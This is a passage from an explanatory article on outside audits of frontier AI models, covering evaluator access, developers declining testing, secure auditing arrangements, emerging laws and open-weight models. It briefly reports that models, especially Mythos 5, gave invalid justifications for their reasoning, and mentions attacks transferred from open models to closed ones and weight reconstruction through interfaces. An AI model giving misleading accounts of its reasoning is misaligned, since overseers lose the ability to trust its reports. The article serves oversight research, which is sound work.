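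Evaluators such as AISI therefore have more access than ordinary customers, even when they can't read activations, because they can test a model without its filters and read its reasoning. METR, an independent evaluator, made a different arrangement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents in Anthropic's own tests. METR can read a wide range of transcripts and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. Much of this is outside-the-box access, from which investigators can learn things they can't learn from activations, such as who configured the test and what the developer knew.

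The developer can still decline to take part. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing, the first time it had done so with a model. Casper and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers have strong incentives to limit access because an audit might expose weak performance or create legal liability. They also worried that if black-box audits became normal practice, regulators would adopt them as the standard.

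### Access without handing over the weights

Developers also have a legitimate worry that auditors might leak their models. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this risk, including de facto white-box access through an interface. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model with the same structure, then send them to the developer to run on the real one.

An interface that gives auditors a model's internal values is difficult to design because its outputs may allow someone to reconstruct the weights. Carlini and colleagues' attack needed only an ordinary commercial interface, and internal values would give an attacker more information. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes when a developer considers an auditor's request unsafe.

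Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, which would give them more freedom but require them to travel. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends inspectors to nuclear sites, and employs more than 300 of them. Financial auditing offers legal models, including confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that with such rules an auditor would be no more likely to leak secrets than the developer's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

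Access to activations may not be enough if a problem began during training. Apollo Research, which had three co-authors on the paper by Casper and colleagues, argued in July 2026 that outside assessments of training runs should become standard.

The law does not yet guarantee outside auditors this kind of access. Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the requirement doesn't start until 2028. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions. Signing the code is voluntary but gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model and to request access through an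 interface or other technical means, including source code. This power doesn't entitle independent researchers to examine a model.

### Models with public weights

Anyone can use white-box methods on a model whose weights are public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that in December 2026 the best of these models were about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Researchers therefore don't need a developer's permission to study the internals of models nearly as capable as the leading products.

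Some attacks developed with access to an open model's internals also work on closed models. Casper and colleagues note that researchers designed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients from open models. An auditor can do the same and then test the attack on a closed system with ordinary queries.

Probes and steering vectors don't transfer easily between models, because they depend on how a particular network encodes information. Behaviour also differs between models. Järviniemi and colleagues found invalid justifications in models from several developers, but these were especially prominent in Mythos 5. Researchers could use an open model to study how such reasoning arises, but they would need Anthropic's cooperation to find out what happened inside Mythos 5.
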